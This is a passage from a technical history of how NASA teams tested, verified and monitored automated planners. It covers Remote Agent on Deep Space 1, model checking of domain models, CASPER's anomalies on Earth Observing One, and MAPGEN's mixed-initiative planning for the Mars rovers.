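The team lost a week to an unrelated spacecraft fault in early May, and the project reclaimed another week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. To save time, the team skipped the 12-hour scenario, an easier first test in which the executive would have run a plan made on the ground. They started instead with the two-day scenario, in which Remote Agent made its own plans. At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that this scenario had begun.

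The planner needed 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, and the team could follow its progress on a graph of search depth against the number of steps taken. If the planner never has to undo a choice, the line is a straight diagonal. The day before, the team had run what they believed was the same problem on a ground computer. In flight, the line strayed much further from the diagonal than in that run, which meant the planner was backtracking significantly more. If that had gone on for long, it would have looked like the convergence failures of the previous months.

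The planner then produced a correct plan. The team eventually traced the difference from the rehearsal to a navigation file. The spacecraft's copy contained different asteroid goals from the copy on the ground computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

This case fits one of the usual causes of an unintended plan, an input that differed from what the operators believed, except that here the resulting plan was fine. The team had an identical copy of the onboard planner on the ground to help them predict what it would do, but even an identical planner will give a different answer if it is given a different file. The shape of the search alerted them, which most operators of planning software never look at. A check of the finished plan against the domain model would have found nothing wrong.

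Nayak and colleagues argued that the episode made the demonstration more convincing because the planner had coped with a last-minute change in its goals. Bernard and colleagues were more candid about their discomfort, which they called "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy". They thought their tests of how the planner handled each individual picture mattered more than the new combination of pictures, and argued that confidence in complex behaviour could be built from confidence in its components.

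The test results cast doubt on that argument. The three-value bug came from quantities that caused no trouble one or two at a time. According to the same report, parts of the domain model interacted in unexpected ways, sometimes because people had built them on conflicting assumptions, and this made the model difficult to validate. Monday's plan was good evidence that the planner could handle Monday's goals, but much weaker evidence that it could handle other combinations of goals.

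### The deadlock

Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that the ion engine was still running when Remote Agent should have turned it off. The plan called for the engine to stop, but the executive had got stuck and never sent the command, so the planner was not the cause this time. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so the team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information before ending the run. They estimated that they had met 70 percent of the experiment's objectives.

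The cause was a timing error between two threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the pattern in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A thread checks for new events, finds none, and starts going to sleep until it receives a signal. If the signal arrives after the check but before the thread is asleep, the thread misses it and stays asleep. On Deep Space 1, two threads ended up waiting for each other. Programmers usually prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, but they had left one out here.

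The plan oracle could not have caught this bug, because the plan had no errors. Ordinary testing had also missed it. A team member quoted by JPL said the bug had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. It required an unlikely coincidence of timing, so repeating the same scenarios would not necessarily trigger it.

A model checker had a better chance of finding the error because it tries every order in which the threads can run. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used one on part of the executive and found an error of exactly the same form as the one that later occurred in flight, which was in a part they had not examined. After the flight, a group that had no contact with the debugging team identified a suspicious piece of code by reading it, and a model checker then confirmed the fault.

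The Remote Agent team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and quickly wrote a patch. The project decided not to send the patch to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the fault was judged very unlikely to recur in a short run. The project accepted a new six-hour scenario, which the team had designed and tested overnight in about ten hours. The managers were evidently more comfortable with new goals than with a software patch. The late convergence failures had shown that new goals also carried risks, but the worst likely outcome of such a failure was an idle spacecraft.

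The new scenario ran on Friday 21 May and met the remaining objectives. JPL counted 29 hours of operation that week plus the final six, somewhat less than the 48 hours given in later accounts. During Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, but the team still did not know where the message had gone when Bernard and colleagues wrote their report.

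## Searching a model for bad plans before deployment, 1998 to 2010

The Remote Agent tests sampled a few hundred inputs out of billions, and each input gave the team at most one plan to check. Around the same time, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center explored whether a model checker, which searches programs for errors, could search a domain model for bad plans. This seemed possible because a domain model determines every plan the planner may return, much as a program determines everything a computer may do while running it.

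Pecheur describes the basic procedure in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. The model checker starts from the possible initial states and tries every permitted move from each state it reaches, recording visited states so that it doesn't explore them again. If it finds a sequence of steps that breaks the stated property, it reports that sequence as a counterexample. In a domain model the steps are activities, so the counterexample is a plan or the beginning of one.

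Planners are poor at searching a model for bad plans. ASPEN, for example, looks for a single good plan and explores as little as it can to find one. Even if it never returns a bad plan during testing, the model may still permit one, and a new search routine or an unusual goal might produce it. Havelund, Groce and colleagues, in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, contrast the usual practice at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where people inspected about 100 plans by hand, with a search through billions of possibilities. They also point out that engineers can make a model easier to test by adding constraints, but this leaves the planner less room to respond to surprises.

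### A rover that transmits before it drills

Havelund, Groce and colleagues illustrate the method with a small model of a planetary rover. The rover drills a hole, stores the results in a data buffer, and then uplinks them to a spacecraft. Drilling uses 70 units of power and the uplink uses 30. The battery starts at 75 units and may not fall below 10. A charge adds 25 units and must finish before the drilling does.

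A tool called Map first translates models from ASPEN's modelling language into Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. Each activity becomes a small process with two steps, a start and an end. A process cannot start until its conditions hold, such as a free buffer and enough battery charge. Spin then explores the orders in which the processes can take their steps.

Next, the engineers state a property. They wanted to see a plan that included an uplink, so they set Spin to prove that no such plan existed. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the forbidden behaviour is

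$$\Diamond\, \text{uplinkEnd}$$

which means that an uplink ends at some point. Any execution that satisfies this formula comes back as a counterexample.

The model checker Spin found a bad plan in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled anything. The model required an empty buffer for drilling, but it allowed an uplink whenever no other activity was using the buffer. The fix added two lines to the model, so that an uplink requires a full buffer and leaves it empty.

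On the next run Spin found no counterexample, which in this case meant that there was no plan. The battery would have ended at

$$75 + 25 - 70 - 30 = 0$$

units, below its minimum of 10. The engineers raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity to 110, and Spin produced an acceptable order: drill, charge, uplink. (On a real mission this repair would be legitimate only if the battery actually held that much. Otherwise someone would have to settle for a shallower hole or a longer charge.)

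The power shortage also means that the first counterexample was only the beginning of a plan. In the original model the rover could transmit first, but no order of activities left enough power to complete the experiment. A planner that had to complete it would have found no plan, and the error that allowed the rover to transmit first would have stayed hidden. If an engineer had corrected the battery first, the rover could have transmitted an empty buffer, charged and then drilled, finishing with exactly 10 units.

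With the corrected battery and the old uplink rule, Spin might also have returned the good plan first, and the engineers might have stopped there. It is safer to describe the bad plan directly:

$$\neg\,\text{drillEnd}\ \ U\ \ \text{uplinkEnd}$$

Here $U$ means "until", so the formula describes an execution in which no drilling ends before an uplink does. Spin searched the repaired model for such an execution and found none.

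### From a toy robot to a working satellite

The earliest of these experiments, by Penix, Pecheur and Havelund in 1998, used a small model of a robot written in the Remote Agent planner's language. Pecheur recounts that the researchers translated the model by hand for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. One checker, SMV, finished in 0.05 seconds, while the other two, Spin and Murphi, each took about 30 seconds. Planner models leave many possibilities open, so many states are reachable from any one state. Spin and Murphi have to visit these states one at a time, whereas SMV handles whole sets of states at once by storing a logical condition that they share.

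None of the three could represent durations, so the researchers left out the model's timing information. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund handled time with a model checker that gives each component a clock. In their example, a rover waits for up to 10 time units, drives for 5 to 20 and picks up a rock in 3 to 9, so it has the rock after 8 to 39 units. They entered the goal as a property, and UPPAAL returned the same sequence of activities as the planner.

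They concluded that the translation worked for models of limited size, but that complete planning models were much too complex for it. Cesta and colleagues later listed this paper among work that had validated the domain model of Remote Agent's planner, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

In 2005 a Jet Propulsion Laboratory group that included Gerard Holzmann, who created Spin, used Spin to check a planner's domain model. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) expressed the model in Promela and formally specified the properties a desirable plan must have. They described the result as a guarantee that possible plans would have those properties. Such a guarantee requires the search to cover every reachable state.

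Map, which Havelund, Groce and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2008, automated the translation. They tried it on the model that ASPEN was using to command the Earth Observing One satellite. The model had well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers were worried about the satellite's data recorder. Two imaging instruments could read from it and write to it, and a read must never overlap with a write.

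Spin explored 10 million states in 11.6 minutes on one processor, or 89 seconds on eight. A longer run covered 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days on one processor, or eight hours on eight. Neither run found a violation. Both used a memory-saving method that keeps only a few bits for each visited state, so the search can treat a new state as already visited and skip the states that follow from it. Havelund, Groce and colleagues say they verified the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but they don't give the probability or estimate how much of the state space was left unsearched. The results are reassuring about the recorder and cover far more than 100 plans checked by eye, but they don't prove that it has no unsafe plans.

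### Using the planner as the tester

*PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) describes a tool that turns a flight rule, such as a requirement to stow all instruments while the rover is moving, into extra goals for the planner. The tool writes these goals in PDDL, the standard language of planning competitions, so it doesn't need to translate anything into a model checker's language.

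In a negative test, an engineer asks the planner for a plan that breaks the rule. In the truck example, the engineer would add the goal of delivering before 08:00, and the planner would return the plan with the 06:00 arrival. If the planner returns such a plan, the domain model has an error. If it returns nothing, the result is ambiguous, because the planner may have missed a plan that the model permits. Raimondi and colleagues call this potentially the most critical situation.

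Positive tests deal with rules that a plan never triggers. Remote Agent's oracle also flagged such rules. A model checker will report the rule about instruments as true even if the rover never moves. *PDVer* adapts a standard from aviation software that requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. One resulting test would require a plan in which the rover moves with its instruments stowed.

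Raimondi and colleagues tried the tool on a rover problem from a planning competition. One test covered every location at once, and the planner found no plan because the problem didn't allow it. When they restricted the test to one location, the planner succeeded. Another test failed because the chosen location had no soil to analyse. Neither failure revealed an error in the domain model, so a person still had to work out what each result meant. The extra goals did not noticeably slow the planner.

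### Checking a single plan

Validating a plan is a much smaller job than searching a model for bad ones. ICAPS, the field's main conference, hosts an archive from the 2002 planning competition that includes an early plan validator. It checked a plan's syntax, types and validity, but could not yet handle continuous effects, such as a battery that drains steadily during a drive. The tool became known as VAL, and Howey and Long described it in 2003.

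A validator steps through the plan, checking each action's preconditions and then whether the goal is met. Suppose the rover's plan is a single uplink and its goal is to complete one. In the original model, the buffer is free and the battery drops from 75 to 45, so the plan passes. After the repair, the same plan fails at its only step because the buffer is empty. The validator works correctly both times, and the result differs only because of the change to the model.

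The work of validating a plan grows with the plan's length, so a validator can check every plan before use, even when nobody has examined the planner that produced it. However, it can't detect problems in plans that have not yet been generated.

| Check | If it reports a problem | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | This plan breaks the domain model | This plan is valid in the domain model |
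| Model checker, complete search | The translated model permits a behaviour that breaks the property | The translated model permits no such behaviour |
| Model checker, partial search | Same as above | No violation turned up in the part it searched |
| Planner given a bad goal | The planner can produce a plan that breaks the rule | The planner found no such plan, but one may exist |

All of these methods depend on what people have written down. A validator using Remote Agent's domain model would have passed the plan that switched the camera off three times. A model checker could have searched for plans that switch the camera off, and would probably have found one quickly, but only if an engineer had thought to state that as a property. An engineer who had thought of it could also have added the constraint to the domain model. The search is most useful for rules that people believe the model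 already enforces, like the one about the satellite's recorder, where an error might come from several constraints that each look right.

### Size, translation and time

The number of states is the best-known obstacle. Pecheur wrote in a set of slides that a system of $K$ components with $N$ states each can have up to $N^K$ states overall. Ten components with four states each give about a million combinations, which are easy to search. Twenty give about 1.1 trillion. At the speed of the longer Earth Observing One run on eight processors, visiting all of them would take nearly five months, even with enough memory. Engineers can leave out parts of the model that don't affect the property being checked. Map did some of this automatically, and in the rover example it dropped the name of the hole.

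Translation took more human effort than verification. When the Ames group checked part of Remote Agent's executive, building a suitable model by hand took about a month and a half of work, and verifying it took less than a week. Domain models are easier to translate because they are already abstract descriptions, but translation can still introduce mistakes. ASPEN models can call functions written in C++, which Map did not convert, so the user had to rewrite the drilling model's formula for power by hand. If the user gets such a formula wrong, Spin will search a slightly different model from the one the planner uses.

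Engineers can usually detect a false alarm caused by a bad translation by tracing the counterexample back to its source. When the search finds no violation, they have no counterexample to trace, so a translation error can go unnoticed. Pecheur therefore saw model checking mainly as a way to prove systems wrong, and recommended using it alongside testing.

Map also left out durations, real numbers and priorities. Havelund, Groce and colleagues argued that many important properties depend only on the order of events, which is true of the recorder. But the Remote Agent bug that pairwise testing missed depended on three durations, and a search that ignores durations can't determine whether a turn fits.

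A model checker could still help diagnose convergence failures. Khatib and colleagues suggested using UPPAAL as an independent problem solver to check the planner. If UPPAAL finds a plan where the planner found none, the fault lies in the planner's search. Remote Agent's testers had found convergence failures slow to diagnose, but the full Remote Agent model was too complex for UPPAAL.

### Adoption

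No published case from these years appears to show a space mission requiring model checking of its planner's domain model before launch. The Earth Observing One study examined a model already being used to command the satellite. Raimondi and colleagues wrote that engineers at Ames still checked domain models against flight rules by hand, relying on their own expertise, with no guarantee of coverage.

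In the preface to a 2005 collection, *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues wrote that most errors in planning systems had been found in the domain models, and that very few tools existed to validate them. Pecheur attributed this to the work involved. Specialists did most model checking away from the main project, and he expected developers to adopt it only once it was as easy as pressing a button in their usual tools.

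Engineers at Kennedy Space Center were modelling a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model was for Livingstone, the diagnosis program from Remote Agent. A translator let the engineers state properties in Livingstone's language and run the model checker SMV without learning its syntax. The model had a huge number of states, but all of them lay within three steps of the start, and SMV could process it in under a minute.

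Cesta and colleagues also added two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL, to the software around the Mars Express planner to check the planner's domain model and its finished plans. In 2010 the planner was still in advanced testing at the European Space Agency.

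## The onboard planner of Earth Observing One, from 2003

Havelund, Groce and colleagues searched for recorder errors in the domain model of a planner with years of service in orbit on Earth Observing One. NASA launched the satellite in November 2000 to try out new instruments for photographing land. It had finished its main mission by 2003, when a team led by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory began testing autonomous software on it. That software became the satellite's main control system in the winter of 2004–05, and it produced the clearest published example of an unintended plan on a spacecraft.

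The planner, CASPER, is a version of ASPEN that runs on board and keeps repairing its plan as new readings arrive. An executive program called SCL expanded each planned activity into commands and sent them to the satellite's original flight software. CASPER needed tens of minutes to revise a plan on the satellite's slow processor, while SCL could respond within seconds.

### The deleted contact

On 31 January 2005 the satellite failed to start a scheduled radio contact with the ground. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, trace the failure to an unscheduled contact several hours earlier, which staff had arranged without going through CASPER. Operators had switched on the satellite's transceiver (its radio transmitter and receiver) by hand, then switched it off when they finished. In between, the following happened:

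1. SCL recorded that the transceiver was on and passed the change to CASPER.
2. CASPER updated its forecast. As far as the plan showed, the transceiver would still be on when the next scheduled contact began.
3. That contact started with a command to turn the transceiver on. The domain model allowed the transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off, so turning it on twice was a conflict.
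4. CASPER repaired the conflict by deleting the contact.

When the operators switched the transceiver off, the conflict disappeared and all later contacts fit into the plan again. CASPER did not restore the deleted contact, because inserting an activity so close to its start time was risky.

The repaired plan was valid but unintended. The main cause was a wrong constraint, since turning on a transceiver that is already on does no harm. The transceiver's reading was correct, but CASPER could not detect that the operators were about to switch the transceiver off. It also had no preference for keeping contacts. Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that they had removed the code for improving plans according to preferences, along with other unneeded parts, to make the program small enough to fly.

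Operators noticed the problem only when the contact didn't start. Telemetry (the readings the satellite sends to the ground) revealed the cause, and the engineers removed the constraint on the transceiver. Tran and colleagues thought this was not ideal but posed no risk to the satellite. It let staff make unplanned contacts without disrupting the rest of the schedule, but CASPER would no longer flag a plan that turned the transceiver on twice by mistake.

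The change was also easy to make. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that changing the model required only a new file and a restart, whereas changing the code meant patching the program in orbit, with many chances for error. On Deep Space 1, a late change to the model had been too much trouble, even when it was needed to keep a camera on.

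Another remedy would have been for CASPER to put off resolving conflicts until it had to. If it had waited in January, the operators would have removed the conflict themselves by switching the transceiver off. The team had started work on this approach but never flew it. But a planner that takes tens of minutes to revise a plan can't leave every repair to the last moment.

The same thing could happen without any operator. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, a 2006 paper by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, describes a device that is due to start at 10:00 but comes on slightly early. CASPER counts the device's power use twice, adding the power it is already using to the power it is scheduled to use from 10:00. If the plan then appears to run short of power later in the day, CASPER may delete activities to make up the difference. The double counting ends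 by 10:00, but the deleted activities may not return, because CASPER tried to restore deleted goals only in the more distant part of its schedule. The paper recommends suppressing the planner's response to operators' manual commands, which it would otherwise treat as unexplained changes.

### Faults in other layers

*Safe Agents in Space* describes three other anomalies, each caused by a fault below the planner. On 1 April 2004, a bug in the flight software's clock code led SCL to record a successful image-processing step as a failure. CASPER had already committed to the next step, but a check in SCL blocked it. CASPER had time to remove another step, due an hour later, from the plan. Both programs responded correctly to the false report, but the image was not analysed.

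In July 2004 the fault was in SCL's rules. One rule required the transceiver's current and voltage to be at the right level before SCL could turn it on, but those readings were meaningless while it was off. SCL therefore did not start sending images to the ground. It also did not erase the stored images, because a second rule required them to reach the ground first. Operators started the transmission by hand, and no images were lost.

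Testing had missed this error because the ground equipment had no transceiver. The simulator always reported the levels of a transceiver that was already on, so the faulty rule passed every time. The engineers removed this rule as well.

On 26 February 2005, SCL sent a second command to close an instrument cover that was already closed. SCL had missed the reading that showed the cover was shut because other software was keeping the processor busy. The extra command was harmless, but Tran and colleagues suggested checking more than one reading before deciding that a command had failed.

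In all three cases SCL either kept the satellite safe or erred on the side of caution. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* gives a fuller list, with about 25 anomalies in the 22 months to July 2005. Many were minor, but the mission lost images in four of them. In the worst, on 21 February 2005, CASPER kept deleting every planned image, and the satellite lost 11. Operators noticed when the images they expected didn't arrive. They couldn't tell why, so they stopped the software.

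The trouble had begun with two overlapping imaging activities. While trying to separate them, CASPER put the satellite into an unusual state that it could not correct automatically. Every later image conflicted with that state, so CASPER deleted them all. The engineers wrote a patch for the scheduling algorithm.

Four months later, overlapping images caused trouble again. This time CASPER kept an activity that opened the instrument covers but not the matching one that closed them, and it again began deleting images. It also kept a command to turn the satellite back towards Earth. Before carrying out that command, SCL found the covers open and closed them, which returned the satellite to normal. JPL cites this as an example of the executive recovering from a problem, but it recovered only because CASPER happened to leave the turn in the plan.

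JPL classed both cases as modelling errors, which it called the most common type. They look more like search errors, because the fix each time was to patch the scheduling algorithm. The report describes 14 anomalies in detail and labels six as software errors, five as modelling errors and three as operator errors. Counting these two cases as software errors would leave only three modelling errors.

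The operator errors also involved missing or awkwardly placed rules. CASPER ignored any new goal due to start within 40 minutes, so that it had time for repairs. On 1 December 2004 this rule excluded an activity that a last-minute image depended on, and CASPER then deleted the image. From then on, each file of goals had a latest upload time, and staff held back the whole file if they missed that time.

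Five days later, two images had the same file number, and the satellite couldn't record the second. CASPER needed a module to enforce unique numbers, but the team had left it out to save space and reduce risk. The engineers put the check in a program on the ground instead.

### A guard at every layer

The team expected some faults to get through, so it designed each layer to check the one above. CASPER checked requests from scientists and from the onboard image analysis, SCL checked CASPER's activities, and the flight software checked SCL's commands.

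Before the flight, specialists on each part of the satellite listed the ways in which commands from the new software could cause damage. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard in the operators' procedures and in each of the three layers of software, and added every one that took a reasonable amount of effort.

Hyperion, an instrument that recorded more than 200 bands of light, could stay on for no more than 19 minutes without overheating. The limit for the Advanced Land Imager was 60 minutes. Direct sunlight could also damage the instruments.

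| Layer | Instrument on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a "turn off" command follows each "turn on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans both commands together, within the limit | Plans turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Turns the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
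| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state if it points near the Sun with the covers open |

The safeguards overlap but use different information. CASPER uses predictions, whereas SCL mostly uses current readings. If CASPER correctly plans to turn Hyperion off after 15 minutes but the command fails, SCL can still turn the instrument off when the limit approaches. If SCL has crashed, the flight software will shut Hyperion down when it gets too hot.

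SCL's checks were less independent of CASPER than the table suggests. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports that the team generated some of the checks automatically from CASPER's domain model. Such a check can detect that the satellite's state has changed since CASPER made the plan, or that CASPER's search has ignored a constraint. It can't detect that a constraint in the model is wrong, because the check is generated from that constraint.

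*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, says that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but its sample of the model requires the cover to be closed, and so does the SCL check generated from that sample. This may be just a slip in the paper, but a real error in the model would spread to the checks in the same way. Remote Agent's testers had avoided the problem by writing a second set of requirements separately from the model. On Earth Observing One, the most independent safeguard was the flight software's fault protection, which was older than CASPER's model.

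The team also had to leave out some of SCL's checks because readings reached SCL at varying rates and some commands could not wait for them. JPL acknowledges that SCL issued these commands without the extra protection, much as the original flight software would have.

The software's safeguards could not have prevented the loss of the January contact, because they examined commands and a deleted activity doesn't produce any. The team had defined safety as the health and continued operation of the satellite, so a plan that did too little could pass every check. During ground tests, a separate program checked whether CASPER had achieved its goals. Similar software in flight could have warned operators that a contact was missing, but they would have needed another contact to receive the warning.

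### Comparing plans with sequences people had written

Remote Agent's testers could check only the requirements that somebody had thought to write down. Earth Observing One's team could also draw requirements from the way people had commanded the satellite by hand for more than two years.

The modellers began with mission reports, the operations manual, and spreadsheets of the required intervals between activities. They also read the lists of conditions that trigger the flight software's fault protection, assuming that acceptable operations shouldn't trigger it. Once they had a draft model, they gave CASPER requests that the satellite had already carried out and compared its commands with the ones people had sent for them.

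If CASPER put two commands in a different order, for example, the model might lack a constraint on one of them. The modellers also compared the satellite's readings from the original operation with those their software predicted. They corrected the model and repeated the comparison several times. Operations staff from several specialties reviewed the results, and then a wider group reviewed the model.

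This method can find a rule that nobody has stated. If operators always wait for an instrument to settle before using it, the wait will appear in the old sequences even if it isn't in any manual. A similar archive for Deep Space 1 might have shown that people normally left the camera on. But a new spacecraft has no such archive. Where one exists, a difference between two sequences may be harmless, so someone has to judge each difference. Old sequences are also little help with new situations. The January deletion came from an operator's action in the middle of an automated plan, a situation that would not have arisen when people wrote all the commands.

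*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* (2003) describes a shadow phase planned for when the software moved to the satellite. CASPER and SCL would receive real readings and produce commands, but would not be able to send them. Engineers would review those commands before giving the software control.

The team also ran more conventional tests, based on 22 variables for the satellite's state and 16 for its goals. They used five values for each variable and planned fewer than 100 pairwise tests like Remote Agent's. They added random variations and modified the simulator so that it could change a variable at any time, even without a command.

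That last kind of test resembles what happened in January, when the transceiver came on without a command from SCL, but the published list of the satellite's 22 state variables doesn't include whether the transceiver is on.

Chien and colleagues found exhaustive testing invaluable for early versions of the software, but for later versions it took months and achieved little. They switched to testing mainly the parts that had changed.

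### Replaying a decision from 248 bytes

When CASPER did something odd, the engineers usually found out afterwards. The satellite had only about eight contacts a day, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes, and recorded readings took about 24 hours to become available. CASPER produced about one telemetry packet a minute and could put 248 bytes in each. The team used 224 of those bytes, divided into three parts.

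The first part covered the program's health, such as its memory use and number of errors. The second recorded CASPER's latest repair: the type of conflict, when it began and ended, how CASPER had tried to fix it, which activity CASPER had changed, and the number of conflicts before and after. The third recorded readings that differed from CASPER's predictions. In a case like January's, packets of this kind would show an unexpected change in the transceiver, then a conflict with the next contact, then a deletion.

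The packet recorded the option CASPER had chosen but not the ones it had rejected. Tran and colleagues explain that a plan can have any number of conflicts, so a list of them might not fit in a packet of fixed size. CASPER wrote the alternatives to longer log files on the satellite, but operators had to request these specially, and a large file could take several contacts to download.

Engineers could replay the decision on the ground by loading the same goals into a copy of CASPER, giving it the recorded changes at the right times, and following its repairs. On Deep Space 1, a different input file had caused a puzzling search, and recording unexpected inputs made such differences easier to find. After the 11 images were lost in February 2005, engineers replayed telemetry from CASPER and found the overlapping activities.

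A replay is reliable only if the copy starts in the same state as the original. The packets were too small to hold CASPER's full state, so the engineers had to reconstruct it. As one check, they compared the copy's initial number of conflicts with that of the planner in flight. This could reveal a mismatch but couldn't prove that the two plans were the same.

### Results over the mission

CASPER's ability to drop an activity without operators' approval was also one of the mission's main benefits. Chien and colleagues describe how, on 7 May 2004, the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and the onboard software detected more heat than before. CASPER scheduled a second photograph and dropped one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy, to make room. The satellite photographed Erebus again about six and a half hours after the first image, a response that would have taken at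 least 12 days under the old procedures. Operators had not foreseen this particular plan, but it followed priorities that scientists had set.

By August 2005 the software had taken more than 3,000 images. JPL reports that annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and attributes about half of the saving to the software. JPL also claims a hundredfold increase in scientific return, based on a set of volcano, ice and flood observations for which the satellite sent 837 megabytes instead of 97,350. This figure measures the reduction in data sent, so it represents a scientific gain only if the unsent data was of little use.

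The satellite was meant to last about a year but was still in use more than a decade after launch. Tech Briefs later reported that the software took about an hour to analyse an image and respond, and described a prototype that might do so in minutes.

By 2008, three people ran the satellite's flight operations. DeHart and Sahin (2008) explain in *Strategies and Techniques for Automation as Implemented in EO-1 Flight Operations* that ASPEN and CASPER produced most of the main command sets, while the flight team prepared all the backup sets on a separate planning system. They warn that automation could lead operators to trust the process instead of examining its output, and could cause a team to forget how the work was done. They recommend occasionally carrying out procedures by hand.

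## Planning the Mars rovers' days on the ground, from 2004

The staff who ran the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity examined the plan as a fixed part of every working day. They had software that could plan the whole day, but they rarely used it, even though its plans were valid and contained nearly as many observations as possible.

The rovers landed in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every Martian day. During the main mission, staff had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next observations, build a plan and turn it into commands. Scientists asked for more than a rover could do so that no time or power would be wasted, and someone then had to decide what to leave out.

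The software was MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator. "Mixed-initiative" means that a person and the software both work on the plan. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe how MAPGEN joined two existing programs. One was a JPL plan editor that could point out problems but not fix them, and the other was EUROPA, a planner from NASA's Ames Research Center.

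### The approval meeting

MAPGEN's operator was called the Tactical Activity Planner. The operator presented the finished plan at a meeting where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes. The operator therefore had to understand the plan, defend it and sign it off.

MAPGEN's "plan all" function filled the day from the list of requests without further help. Bresina and colleagues say it worked well and scheduled nearly the maximum number of observations. But its plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting. They were also often poor by standards that the domain model and priorities didn't include.

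A person might schedule all the arm work in the morning and all the photographs in the afternoon, a plan they could explain to the meeting in one sentence. A search designed only to fit in more observations won't necessarily group them that way.

The evidence for "rarely used" is the developers' account, which gives no counts. They had little reason to exaggerate people's reluctance to use their software, though they seem to have been unsure how strongly to word their account. In an earlier draft, Bresina and colleagues wrote that the plans "did not allow" the operator to explain their structure, but they softened this to "made it difficult" in the final version.

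The two complaints need different remedies. Engineers can, at least in principle, add a missing preference to the software. But a plan that satisfied every preference might still be hard to explain, and early user tests had found that operators couldn't analyse a complete automatic plan in the time they had.

### Three pictures of the sky

Operators could specify in MAPGEN what an observation required but had almost no way to specify what would make one observation better than another. Bresina and colleagues give the example of three atmospheric images that must be taken 30 minutes to six hours apart. Scientists would like them as far apart as possible, but MAPGEN accepted only the two limits.

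Suppose that the light is good enough from 09:00 to 15:00. All the plans in this table are valid:

| Times of the images | Shortest gap | Sum of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, 09:30, 10:00 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 09:00, 09:30, 15:00 | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| 09:00, 12:00, 15:00 | 3 hours | 6 hours |

The first plan records only one hour of the morning, so it is of little use for studying how the atmosphere changes during the day. But MAPGEN had no basis for ranking the third plan higher. The early images might even seem better for fitting in more work, since they leave the rest of the day free.

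An operator could try to get the third plan by raising the minimum gap to three hours. That works unless a radio contact occupies the rover from 11:45 to 12:15, in which case the middle image can't be at noon and no valid plan exists. Lowering the minimum to two hours allows a plan again, but it also permits images at 09:00, 11:00 and 13:00. The best remaining plan has the middle image at 11:45 or 12:15, with a shortest gap of 2 hours 45 minutes. The operator would have to find that figure by trial and error. Bresina and colleagues thought this way of expressing preferences was too slow and too primitive.

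They were extending the software to accept preferences directly, as ASPEN already did. This raises the question of how to combine several preferences into one judgement of the plan. If the planner adds up the gaps, the total is

$$(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_2) = t_3 - t_1$$

and the time of the middle image, $t_2$, drops out. The second and third plans then score the same. If the planner instead judges a plan by its shortest gap, the third plan wins. Both rules were among four that the group had studied, and somebody still has to choose the one that matches what the scientists mean by "far apart".

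Other preferences were harder to write down. Scientists had views on which observations could be cut with the least harm. Operators wanted sensible patterns of power use over the day, a battery left well above its minimum in the evening, and a plan that would be easy to turn into commands. Bresina and colleagues considered it infeasible to encode everything that made a plan good. The factory researchers had found much the same with their schedulers' knowledge.

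### A few activities at a time

Operators mostly built the plan in small pieces. Requests not yet in the plan were listed in a window called the hopper. The operator selected a few of them and had MAPGEN fit them around the activities already planned, or took a single activity and suggested a time for it. After each step, the operator could check and adjust the result. A complete plan was also ready at almost any moment, which was useful when a deadline was approaching.

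Bresina and colleagues say that repeating this step led to a result similar to that of "plan all". If so, much of the objection to the automatic plans was to receiving them all at once. Operators who had watched a plan being built could explain why an observation was in the afternoon, without having to work out the reason from the finished plan. But the results were only similar, and the operators' adjustments along the way may have supplied some of the missing preferences.

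For this to work, MAPGEN had to add an activity without rearranging the others. It stored a range of possible times for each activity and showed the operator one of them. It also kept a reference schedule, normally the plan last shown on screen. After each change, it left each activity at its reference time if that was still allowed and otherwise moved it to the nearest allowed time. For example, if a photograph was scheduled for 10:00 and a new constraint meant it could start no earlier than 10:20, MAPGEN moved it to 10:20, even if the whole afternoon was free. Factories troubled by schedule nervousness had good reasons to want the same stability.

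The reference schedule also gave operators a limited way to express preferences about start times. They could sketch a plan in the hopper, even one that broke some rules, and MAPGEN would search for a valid plan close to it.

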